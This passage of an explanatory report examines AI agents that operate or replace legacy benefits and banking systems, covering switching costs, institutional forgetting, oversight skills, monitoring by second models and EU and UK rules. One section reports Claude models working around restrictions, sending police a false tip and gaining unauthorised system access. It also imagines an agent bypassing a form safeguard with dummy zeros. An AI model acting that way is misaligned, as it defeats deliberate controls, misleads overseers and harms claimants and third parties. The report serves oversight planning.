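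It is unclear what became of the DOGE plan. There seems to be no public account of a completed rewrite, which the government would probably have announced. The critics' fear was reasonable given the models of the time, since even a year later the agents that Tchourakov and colleagues tested rarely migrated COBOL correctly.

Completed AI-assisted replacements at banks are also hard to find. Thomas names three IBM customers, but describes faster analysis and development, not finished replacements. Royal Bank of Canada used IBM's tool to map the dependencies of its core applications. The National Organization for Social Insurance cut the time to find unnecessary code from about eight hours to about 30 minutes. ANZ Bank reduced manual operations by 60% with newer development tools.

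These cases support the claim that AI makes old systems cheaper to understand. There is still little evidence that it makes the whole replacement cheaper. The lack of finished projects is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because large migrations take years and models that can convert COBOL this well appeared only in the autumn of 2026.

### Does anyone understand the new system?

A successful migration could still leave the agency with a Java program that nobody on its staff understands. Mistral's first attempt, for example, produced C++ that worked but kept the old structure, so a C++ programmer would have found it almost as puzzling as the Fortran. Vals AI scores code quality separately from accuracy, and finds that the models that pass the most tests don't always write the clearest code.

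Peter Naur would have expected a translation to disappoint, because rewriting a program in another language does not restore the understanding lost when its team left. His remedy was to start afresh. Agents make that cheaper too, but if they also design the new program, the team may understand it little better than it would have understood a translation.

The people who confirm the new system's rules and investigate the differences between the two versions are the most likely to learn how it works. An agency that gives this work to its own clerks and programmers would have staff who know why the new program ignores abandoned claims. If it hires consultants instead, they will take that knowledge with them to their next client.

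Even without such staff, the agency would be better off than before. It would have thousands of tests, which the old system never had. It could hire from a much larger pool of programmers, and the next generation of AI agents would work in a language they handle well.

### Will people read the documentation?

AI-written documentation could fall behind the code, just as the old documentation did. Mistral's method offers some protection. Its software drew the tree of Fortran routines, and more than a hundred agents documented them, starting with routines that call no others and working upwards. The agents placed the documentation next to the code, and another agent regularly checked for new documentation, reviewed it and scheduled corrections. An agency could use the same arrangement to update the documentation whenever the code changes.

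However, the reviewing agent might misunderstand the program in the same way as the writing agent. Tests are a better safeguard where they apply. If the documentation states that the program drops the cents, the agency can keep a test that fails if the program stops dropping them. No test can confirm that the legislature wanted the cents dropped, so statements about reasons need a source, such as a section of the law or the name of the official who decided.

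Nobody seems to have measured whether maintainers read documentation written by AI. There are reasons to doubt that they would use it. The Finnish accountants rarely used the key that explained their program's calculations, and the programmers in Naur's example had the relevant pages but didn't see that they applied. An agent that answers questions might help people more than thousands of pages would, but someone still has to know enough to ask why the form needs two saves. The agency could test the documentation by giving it to a new programmer along with last year's change requests, then counting how many of the affected programs they identify without an agent's help.

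## When does replacing an old system stop being worthwhile?

AI can reduce the cost of both replacing an old system and keeping it. An agency has to compare the two savings, and the result can change over time because the cost of replacement depends partly on what the staff still know about the system.

Economists call the cost of changing sellers a switching cost. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say this cost arises when a buyer would have to repeat an investment with a new seller, such as buying equipment or learning to use a product. They cite Greenstein's study of mainframe purchases by US federal agencies in the 1970s. The agencies tended to buy from their existing vendor, even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons it might suit them.

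### How QWERTY outlasted its purpose

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the typewriter keyboard to illustrate path dependence, in which early events can keep a technology in use after the reasons for it have gone. Christopher Sholes arrived at most of the QWERTY layout by trial and error around 1870, to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Other inventors had already designed typewriters without those arms, some with a more sensible keyboard. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without the arms began to offer QWERTY as well.

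David's explanation is that typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout, and each new QWERTY typist made the layout cheaper for the next office to use. Because typists found it hard to retrain and manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, it was more profitable in the short run to adapt the machines to the typists.

In the benefits office, the agent is easier to change than the old form, so the office adapts the agent to the form. The form, the overnight job and the programs around them depend on one another much as typewriters and typists did, and people need years to learn how they fit together. But as fewer people learn COBOL, each organization still using it probably has to pay more for the skill.

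Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, put the effect of numbers into a mathematical model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. A buyer who prefers A compares these payoffs:

A: a + r × nA
B: b + r × nB

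Here a is greater than b, nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the benefit that each of them adds. This buyer will still choose B once B's lead, nB − nA, exceeds (a − b) / r. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead keeps growing. A chance run of early buyers who prefer B can be enough to cause this. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concluded that an economy can become locked in to a path that isn't necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies can't easily change.

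Agents that operate old systems may compete with AI tools that replace those systems. Vendors can improve both by learning from failures, so if most agencies start with agents because they are quicker to install, agents could improve faster and attract still more agencies. This is speculative, and the two may not be real rivals, because they often run on the same AI models and progress in one probably helps the other.

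### Staying can be the right choice

Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that being stuck with an earlier choice often involves no mistake. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which the benefits office can illustrate.

If the office keeps its old form because a new one would cost more than it saved, this is first-degree path dependence. Past choices have limited its options, but nothing has gone wrong. In the second degree, the office brings in an agent, its staff forget how the form works, and it later regrets the choice, but nobody could have foreseen this at the time. In the third degree, people knew about a better, feasible option and still didn't take it.

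Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a real economic failure, and that writers often support claims about it with evidence of the milder kinds. They also dispute David's QWERTY example. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days, but Liebowitz and Margolis had found the case highly problematic in an earlier paper. If Dvorak wasn't much better, QWERTY's success did little harm. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that path dependence has subtler policy implications than his critics had assumed.

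In their objection, they point out that a firm should keep an inferior technology as long as running it costs less than the full cost of the new one, including the purchase price. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online reading guide, uses an equivalent test, comparing the present value of the gain with the switching cost.

### A worked example

The following model applies this test to the benefits agency. It is only an illustration, and all its figures are invented. The agency should replace its system if

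(old running cost − new running cost) / discount rate > K

where K is the replacement cost:

K = B + R(1 − h)

B is the cost of building the new system. R is what it would cost to rediscover every unwritten rule in the old one, and h is the share of those rules that staff still know. Dividing a yearly saving that lasts indefinitely by the discount rate gives its value today.

Suppose the old system costs $10 million a year to run and a new one would cost $6 million. At a discount rate of 8%, saving $4 million a year is worth $50 million. If B is $30 million, R is $40 million and the staff know three quarters of the rules, K is $40 million. That is less than the $50 million saved, so the agency should replace the system.

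Then the agency brings in an agent, which cuts the cost of running the old system to $8 million a year, including the agent's fees. A new system would now save only $2 million a year, which is worth $25 million, less than the $40 million it would cost. On these figures, the agency is right to keep the old system. At 8%, spending $40 million is equivalent to spending $3.2 million every year, so the new system would cost $9.2 million a year in total. That is less than the $10 million the agency used to spend but more than the $8 million it spends now.

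If the staff forget 20% of what they know each year, then after five years h falls from 75% to about 25%, and K rises to about $60 million.

| Situation | Value of the saving | K | Worth replacing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, today | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Agent, today | $25 million | $40 million | No |
| Agent, five years later | $25 million | $60 million | No |
| Agent, five years later, counting the risk of failure | $37.5 million | $60 million | No |
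| Five years later, after the agent's savings have disappeared | $50 million | $60 million | No |

The agent makes replacement unattractive before anyone has forgotten anything, but forgetting matters more if circumstances change. If the agent's vendor raised its fees until the old system cost $10 million a year again, the agency could no longer justify the replacement it should have made five years earlier. At 20% a year, less than two years of forgetting is enough to make replacement unjustifiable even at that cost.

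If the agency would have lost 10% of its knowledge a year without an agent, K would have reached about $52 million, and the agent would have caused only $8 million of the $20 million increase.

### How much would AI have to save?

AI can also reduce K. After five years of forgetting, it would have to cut K by more than 58% to make replacement worthwhile for an agency that still had its cheap agent. Even if AI recovered the lost rules for free, building the new system would still cost $30 million, and the saving is worth only $25 million. AI would therefore also have to make building and testing much cheaper, but the savings measured so far are mostly in understanding old code.

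An agency could sensibly wait if it expected replacement costs to fall quickly. In this example, AI would need to cut them by about 8% a year just to offset the loss of institutional knowledge. That seems achievable given how fast models have improved at converting COBOL, but staff time and testing may not get cheaper as quickly.

Agents might also make the new system cheaper to run. If an agent saved $2 million a year on either system, replacement would still be worth $50 million. The saving from replacement halves in the example only because the agent helps with the old system and not the new one. Agents may well be more useful on newer software, which usually has proper interfaces and is written in languages that models handle better.

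The risk of failure strengthens the case for replacement. A 5% yearly chance of a failure that costs $20 million is an expected loss of $1 million a year, so avoiding it is worth $12.5 million today. With that included, AI would have to cut K by about 38% instead of 58%. It could do this by cutting the cost of rediscovering the rules by three quarters, even if building costs stayed the same.

The $20 million covers only the agency's own losses. When states paid benefits late in 2020, much of the cost fell on claimants and on the businesses where they would have spent the money. If each failure cost the public another $180 million, avoiding the risk would be worth $125 million, and replacement would be worthwhile in every situation in the table. An agency that considered only its own budget could then be in third-degree lock-in, because a better option was available but the people who would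 benefit from it weren't the ones deciding.

This assumes that replacement would remove the risk. Florida's newer system still had trouble in 2020, and TSB's failure happened during a replacement. A one-in-ten chance of a $50 million failure during the move would add $5 million to K.

### How fast do organisations forget?

The 20% rate is a guess, but researchers have tried to measure how fast organisations forget. They usually start from the learning curve, the fall in labour needed per unit as a factory gains experience. If costs rise again after production slows, the factory may have lost some of what it learned.

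Linda Argote and colleagues applied this method to the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Their 1990 estimates implied that a yard would keep only a few percent of its knowledge after a year without production. Lanier Benkard later estimated that Lockheed lost about 40% of its knowledge each year while building its L-1011 airliner.

Other researchers have challenged both results. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used National Archives records to account for changes in what the yards were building. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller, and the true rate "may well be zero".

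*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a similar reassessment of aircraft production by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what else had gone wrong on the assembly line. The researchers accounted for strikes, parts shortages and airlines that needed spare parts taken from unfinished planes. These disruptions explained the MD-80's costs very well without any organisational forgetting. When the researchers included them for another airliner, the L-1011, forgetting explained much less of its costs. Costs rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had replaced the strikers on the production line, so some people in the company were still practising the work.

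Research closer to office work also finds little forgetting. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no forgetting. In a study of more than 2,700 quality improvements at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer, reported by the University of Illinois, forgetting affected 16% of the gains from repeating the work and 13% of those from deliberate efforts to improve it.

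Taken at face value, these later studies make 20% look too high. But the people in them mostly kept doing the work, whereas a clerk stops when an agent takes over all their claims. The studies also measured cost or quality. A shipyard could be as fast as ever even if nobody there could explain why it did things in a certain order, and an agency needs such explanations when it writes new software.

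The right rate for a benefits office could therefore be close to zero if clerks still handle the difficult claims, or far above 20% if one person knows most of the rules and retires. The model's results vary less than this range might suggest:

| Knowledge lost each year | Share of rules known after five years | K | Cut in K needed with the agent in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | $40 million | 38% |
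| 5% | 58% | $47 million | 47% |
| 20% | 25% | $60 million | 58% |
| 40% | 6% | $68 million | 63% |

K can never exceed $70 million, because an agency that knows none of the rules can't lose any more knowledge of them. The main uncertainty may be in R, since few agencies could say how many unwritten rules their system has.

### Who trains the next experts?

R also depends on the supply of people who are good at working out what old systems do. If every agency stops training them, each agency will find them harder to hire.

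*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses an economic model of this problem in which people work first as novices and then as experts. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and pick up the expert's tacit knowledge by working alongside them. In the next period, they become experts as skilled as the one they worked for. Experts differ in skill, and each can oversee only a limited amount of work.

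If each expert's work involves ten routine tasks, each of which takes one novice, and machines can do six of them, every active expert needs four novices. Since the model has as many novices as experts, the best quarter of the experts train the entire next generation, and the rest have no novices and produce nothing.

If machines learn to do eight of the tasks, each active expert needs only two novices, so the best half of the experts now do the training. Output rises at once, because machines are more productive than novices and more experts are at work. But half of the novices now learn from experts who weren't previously good enough to train anyone, and these novices will later pass on weaker skills. This can slow growth even though every novice still has a job.

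The best experts have little reason to prevent this. A novice would earn much more over a career after training with one of them, but novices in the model have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't have yet, so the most they can offer is to work for free. Once a machine does the task better, even free labour isn't enough to make the expert keep the training place.

Ide also describes how automation could improve training. If it saved experts enough supervision time, the best ones could take on more work and train more novices than before. New technology can also create tasks that need people. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points more to a loss of training places, but acknowledges that it doesn't yet show where the affected workers go instead.

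The model doesn't fit legacy systems closely, because many agencies had no novice working with their last COBOL programmer even before they had AI agents. But the incentive problem still applies, because an agency that trains a young programmer on its old system pays the whole cost, while the programmer may take the general part of the skill to another employer. David noticed the same problem with typing, which few businesses had reason to teach because typists could easily leave. Knowledge of an agency's own rules is less useful elsewhere, so the agency has more reason to pay for that training if it expects to need the knowledge.

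### Dependence on the agent's vendor

An agency that uses an AI agent to keep its old system running depends on the agent's vendor as well as on the system. Its staff write instructions for the agent, save corrections in it and test it on their own forms. They may have to repeat much of this work with another vendor, which makes it harder to switch.

Farrell and Klemperer show how such a cost can lead to a pricing pattern they call "bargains-then-ripoffs". In their simplest model, a customer buys a product twice, and changing sellers in between costs the customer an amount s. At the second sale, the current seller can charge almost s more than its rival's costs without losing the customer. Sellers know this, so they compete for the first sale by charging s less than their own costs.

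The customer pays the same in total as if switching were free, so an AI agent that starts cheap and later becomes expensive is not necessarily a bad deal for an agency that expects the increase. But Farrell and Klemperer warn that markets usually work less well than this, and they think that on balance switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them.

Suppose changing vendors would cost the benefits agency $5 million in rewriting, testing and security checks. At 8% a year, that equals $400,000 annually, so the vendor could charge about that much more per year than its competitors before the agency would save money by leaving.

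If no other vendor could do the job and the agency's clerks could no longer take over, the agency's only alternative to its current vendor would be to replace the old system. With K at $40 million, the vendor could raise its fees by $1.2 million a year before replacement became cheaper. After five years of forgetting, the vendor could raise them by $2.8 million a year. The agency would have lost bargaining power, much as the Finnish accounting firm risked doing.

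Several companies now sell agents that can work with unfamiliar screens, so most agencies probably won't have to rely on a single vendor. An agency can also reduce the risk of lock-in by setting future prices in the original contract and by keeping its instructions and saved corrections in files that another vendor's agent could use.

Even when vendors compete, the agency needs people who can tell the agent what has changed in benefit law and recognise when it has applied the change incorrectly. A machine learning model trained on past data goes out of date as the world changes, according to a study by Jin Gerlach and Don Lange, summarised by the University of Passau. Somebody then has to repair the model, and the researchers argue that repeated cycles of use and repair create risks for the organisation.

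### Savings now and costs later

Managers who expect to move on in a few years have less reason to worry about this. In the original example, without an agent, replacement costs $40 million and saves $4 million a year. At a discount rate of 8%, the first five years of savings are worth about $16 million, and the savings take 21 years to cover the cost. A manager who counts only the next five years would put off replacement with or without an agent.

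An agent saves that manager's agency $2 million in its first year, and the saving appears in the budget. Over the same year, forgetting adds $6 million to the cost of replacing the old system, but the budget doesn't include this. The agency may never have to pay the $6 million, since it might keep the old system for good or AI might make the lost rules cheap to recover. If it does, a later manager will have to find the money. Bargains-then-ripoffs pricing has a similar effect, because the manager who signs the contract gets the low price and a successor pays the high one.

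Giving more weight to future savings can reverse the decision. At a discount rate of 4%, the $2 million a year that a new system would save, even with the agent in use, is worth $50 million. Replacing the system would then still be worthwhile today, but not after five years of losing institutional knowledge.

These calculations show how a short horizon would affect a manager's decision, but they don't estimate how many managers have one. Some put off replacement because they have seen projects like TSB's go wrong, a reasonable fear even for someone who plans to stay for decades. An agency could still make the hidden cost harder to ignore by updating its estimate of K every year. It could ask staff to explain a sample of the system's known rules without the agent's help, use their score as a rough measure of h, and publish the result beside the agent's savings.

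## What must people know to oversee an agent or take over from it?

To oversee an agent, staff must be able to notice when it has produced a wrong result, explain why, correct the result, and stop the agent while keeping the service running. Each ability depends on different knowledge, and an office can keep one while losing another. A score for how many rules staff can explain therefore measures only part of what an agency needs.

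### Three hundred missing claims

Suppose the vendor updates the model behind the benefits office's agent. On some claims where the screen already shows a confirmation, the new model treats the second save as an accidental duplicate and skips it. This affects 300 of the 2,000 claims the agent enters each day. The form confirms all 300 and the agent reports success, but the overnight job doesn't process them.

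Staff can notice this fault without understanding the overnight job, but they have to know that checking the screen will never reveal it, because a confirmation there proves nothing until the next morning's results are in. A clerk who compares 50 random claims a day with the overnight results would almost certainly find the fault on the first day, because the chance that all 50 are good is about 3 in 10,000 (0.85⁵⁰). Rarer faults take longer to find. If the agent skipped the second save on one claim in 200, the same check would have a 22% chance of catching it on any given day, and about a 92% chance within ten working days.

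Claimants would help too, by phoning when their money didn't arrive. But people have much less reason to phone about an overpayment.

Explaining the fault takes more knowledge, because somebody has to connect the skipped save with the overnight job. A supervisor who knows only the agent would see 300 correct entries and might blame the mainframe. AI can probably help most here, because a coding agent could read the overnight program and find the rule. The supervisor would still have to think to ask about that program.

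Before correcting the error by re-entering the 300 claims, someone has to know whether the system would pay duplicates, because clerks may already have re-entered some claims for people who phoned. They also have to know whether benefits run from the day of the claim. If they do, re-entering Monday's claim with Thursday's date would cost the claimant three days' money. A clerk could know all this without knowing why the second save exists.

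The office can stop the agent in a minute by disabling its account, but it then needs people to enter the 2,000 claims that arrive each day. That would take about 45 practised clerks if each needs ten minutes per claim and works seven and a half hours a day, or about 90 if they are out of practice and take twice as long. An office that bought an agent to save on staff won't have even 45 clerks, but it might keep five in practice to enter the most urgent tenth of the claims.

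Going back to the previous model would be easier, if the vendor still offers it.

### Testing the four abilities

An office can test each ability before it needs it. The costs below are for the invented office.

| Ability | A possible test | Main cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Add known errors to the claims that reviewers check, and count how many they find | Two and a half hours of a clerk's time a day, at three minutes per claim |
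| Explaining | Give staff the records of an old failure and ask them for the cause | One or two people who know both the form and the overnight job |
| Correcting | Have staff repair a damaged day's claims in a test copy of the system | A working test copy that includes the overnight job |
| Stopping and carrying on | Turn the agent off for a day | Enough clerks in practice to enter the urgent claims |

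If a clerk costs $80,000 a year, five cost $400,000, which is a fifth of the $2 million a year that the agent saved in the earlier worked example. The clerks could do the daily checks and take the claims the agent can't handle, which would keep them in practice.

The ability to explain failures is probably the hardest to keep. Serious failures are rare, so the person who understands the overnight job may go years without using that knowledge, and a manager looking for savings will see someone with little to do. The office should test this ability with AI tools, because staff will normally have them, and also without, because one outage could take away both the agent and the tool that explains the code if the same vendor supplies them.

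### When an agent gets round a restriction

The model in this example made an innocent mistake, but an agent may also bypass a control that somebody put there on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models did things the company had not intended on real servers and websites, including some government agencies' sites. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

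Persistence makes an agent useful on a badly designed form, but the agent may not be able to tell from the screen alone whether an obstacle is pointless or a safeguard. If a benefits form can't be submitted without an employer's number, and the agent gets it through by entering a row of zeros, staff will just see another completed claim.

The cases also show how long detection can take. In one, on 18 July 2026, a model sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it ten weeks later, on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

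An earlier and more serious case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search for such incidents relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that contained an incident from January. The company found those transcripts in August.

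According to Anthropic, the models in the four security incidents never tried to hide what they had done. The evidence was in the logs, but for months nobody looked in the right place. A benefits office could also keep complete logs and still miss what an agent had done.

These cases are weak evidence about how often an office's agent would misbehave. They happened in tests and internal use at an AI company, and Anthropic considers the real-world impact of those it reported in October minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs with incidents. Anthropic has since cut live internet access for its internal evaluations while it confirms that its new monitoring works. A benefits office can't cut its agent off from the benefits system, but it can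 limit what the agent's account can change.

### Can other AI do the checking?

AI models can review the logs when there are too many for people to read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The benefits office has only about half a million claims a year, so an AI model could check every one.

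Someone could therefore argue that people no longer need to understand the old system, as long as a second AI model checks the first. How well this works depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that each judged whether the same statements were true. The share of false statements that both accept is

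FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the benefits office has two AI models review the agent's entries, and each wrongly accepts 10% of the bad ones. If their errors were independent, both would accept 10 of every thousand bad entries. At a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' written answers, both would accept about 33. That is more than three times as many, but still far fewer than the 100 a single model would accept.

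In this study, choosing a more accurate checker mattered more than following the usual advice to choose one from a different developer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed the share of false statements that both accepted. That share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Adding more checkers may not help much either, since Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

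*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. This reduces the benefit of better models but doesn't necessarily cancel it. If two checkers each missed 5% of errors instead of 10%, but the correlation between their misses doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, about 26 of every thousand bad entries would get past both, instead of 33.

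Gorbett and colleagues tested open models on simple true-or-false statements, so their rates won't match those of a current model checking benefit claims. They also propose a check an office could try without knowing the right answers. The office would ask each checker about a statement and its opposite, such as "this claim reached the overnight job" and "this claim did not reach the overnight job". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check finds only some errors, because it misses a model that confidently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

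Missing specifications are a harder problem. If nobody has written down that a claim must be saved twice, the agent and every checker will see the confirmation on the screen and conclude that the claim went through. They would agree even if their errors were otherwise independent, because they all lack the same fact. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge that grade work against written criteria, and found that they tended to be wrong in the same places. Unstated conventions were one possible cause, but the data couldn't separate this from others, such as similar training.

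A checker that also had access to the overnight results could find the missing claims without being given the rule. A simple program could do the same by counting 2,000 claims going in and 1,700 coming out. The data available to the checker may therefore matter more than the choice of model. But somebody has to know that the two numbers should match, and decide what to do when they don't.

### What law and regulators require

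Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that judge whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits and most that assess a person's creditworthiness.

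These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for uses such as benefits and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was out, on quality management, so organisations still have no official standard for adequate human oversight. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". An agency should therefore expect much the same duties when the rules take effect.

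Article 14 covers much of the first three abilities and half of the fourth. It requires that someone can stop the AI system, but not that the office can keep paying benefits afterwards. It also concerns knowledge of the AI system rather than of the old software beneath it, so a supervisor could know the agent's limits well and still not know what the overnight job does. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only copies claims into a form might qualify, even though a skipped save can cause someone to lose their benefits.

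The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. A firm that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function must have a plan for leaving that service without disrupting its business. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. DORA also requires all but the smallest firms to assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year, and before and after connecting other technology to them. A bank that puts an agent on top of an old payment system would seem to need an exit plan for the agent and a new risk assessment of the system.

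Since March 2022, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks and insurers to develop, maintain and test a continuity plan and an exit plan for each material outsourcing arrangement. The exit plan has to cover both an orderly departure and a sudden one, such as when the supplier fails. The firm remains responsible for whatever it outsources. Since March 2025, British banks have also had to be able to keep disruption to their important services within limits they set themselves, even in severe but plausible circumstances.

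These financial rules focus on whether the service can continue. A bank could satisfy them by switching to another vendor's agent, even if none of its staff could do the work by hand. That may be a good exit if the new agent doesn't depend on the same underlying model and somebody can tell it about the second save. None of these European and British rules would bind an American state benefits office.

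### An exit plan that nobody has rehearsed

Suppose the office has a 40-page plan for doing without its agent, but nobody has ever tried it. The plan still has some value, because whoever wrote it had to list the agent's tasks, find the contract's notice period and ask whether the vendor would hand over the office's saved instructions. A reader might also notice that two of the five clerks in the plan have retired.

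A plan for staff to take over from an agent is very little evidence that they can still do the work. The plan may allow ten minutes per claim when the clerks now need twenty, or the clerks' accounts may have expired. Organisations also depart from plans under pressure. TSB planned to test both of its data centres together but tested only one, and the agency responsible for Fogbank didn't use its pilot plant as planned.

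A rehearsal can mislead too. If managers announce it a month ahead, pick a quiet day and use their best clerks, it will go better than a real outage. A tabletop discussion will show whether people know whom to call, but not whether they can enter a claim. Even a realistic one-day rehearsal shows only that the office can manage without the agent for a day, while Wisconsin's backlog in 2020 lasted for months.

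The office could first rehearse for one day with one type of claim, which randomly chosen clerks would process while the agent handles the rest. If the clerks forget the second save, only a few dozen claims go missing, and staff watching for the problem can fix them the next morning.

### Drills, registers and named owners

There is little direct evidence that drills preserve office skills. Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, interviewed Esko Penttinen and Joona Ruissalo, two of the researchers who studied the Finnish accounting firm. They recommend training environments without automation, regular workshops on unusual cases, and audits in which staff must justify the software's outputs. They also propose "control points", where employees must show that they understand what the automation has done. These proposals are untested. The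 Finnish firm's accountants recovered much of their skill through workshops and compulsory courses, which suggests that practice can restore lost skills but doesn't show how much practice would have prevented the loss.

People may not need drills to keep some skills. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed about as well after losing their AI tool as they had before getting it. An office can find out how often its clerks need drills by timing a few of them on the same set of test claims after one, three and six months away from the form. If they slow down only after six months, monthly drills would be unnecessary.

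A register of workarounds is a list of what the agent does to get round the old system's flaws. An entry for the second save could include:

- what the agent does, and on which form
- what happens if it doesn't
- the reason, or a note that nobody knows it
- who is responsible for the entry
- when somebody last tested it
- what would make the workaround unnecessary.

The evidence for registers is also indirect and comes mainly from the Finnish firm, which might have avoided its worst mistake if it had kept a list of what the old program did. Registers go out of date, so staff could check each entry once a year by leaving out the workaround in a test copy of the system and seeing what happens.

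Each entry needs a named owner, because a job that belongs to a whole department is easy to neglect. British regulators can hold individual managers responsible, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the supervision of outsourcing in the bank's failed migration. Being responsible gives owners a reason to ask questions, but they may still lack the knowledge they need. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen warns against leaving workers accountable for tasks they don't understand well enough to take over, as happened to the Finnish accountants. Owners should therefore have to pass the tests for their entries and be given time to prepare.

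Gradual replacement tests the same abilities on real work. When the office moves one type of claim to a new system, staff have to find out how the old system handled it, explain the differences that an equivalence test finds, and correct the failures. They learn this while the old system still handles everything else. The evidence for moving gradually comes mostly from comparing cases, such as TSB, which moved in a single weekend, and the financial company that moved its customers in groups, but those organisations differed in other ways too. A gradual project can also stall halfway, and the office would then need people who understood both systems and the agent.

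### From one office to a whole society

Some researchers fear that something similar could happen to society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden takeover or any single dramatic advance in AI, by slowly eroding human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Institutions now need people as workers and officials, which gives people some power over them. As AI takes over these roles, they argue, ordinary incentives alone could lead institutions away from serving human interests, even if each step looks sensible to whoever takes it.

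Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow or reverse it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. Other critics expect AI systems to be obedient enough for their owners to stay in control, and worry more about power ending up with a few owners. Defenders reply that even obedient AI might not help people solve problems that require everyone to cooperate, such as arms races.

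If an office can't enter its own claims, that is at most a small instance of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it could happen even if their larger argument is wrong. The history of benefits systems gives some support to both sides. After states were late paying benefits in 2020, Congress offered them money to modernise their systems, but cut the amount by two-thirds once the emergency was over.
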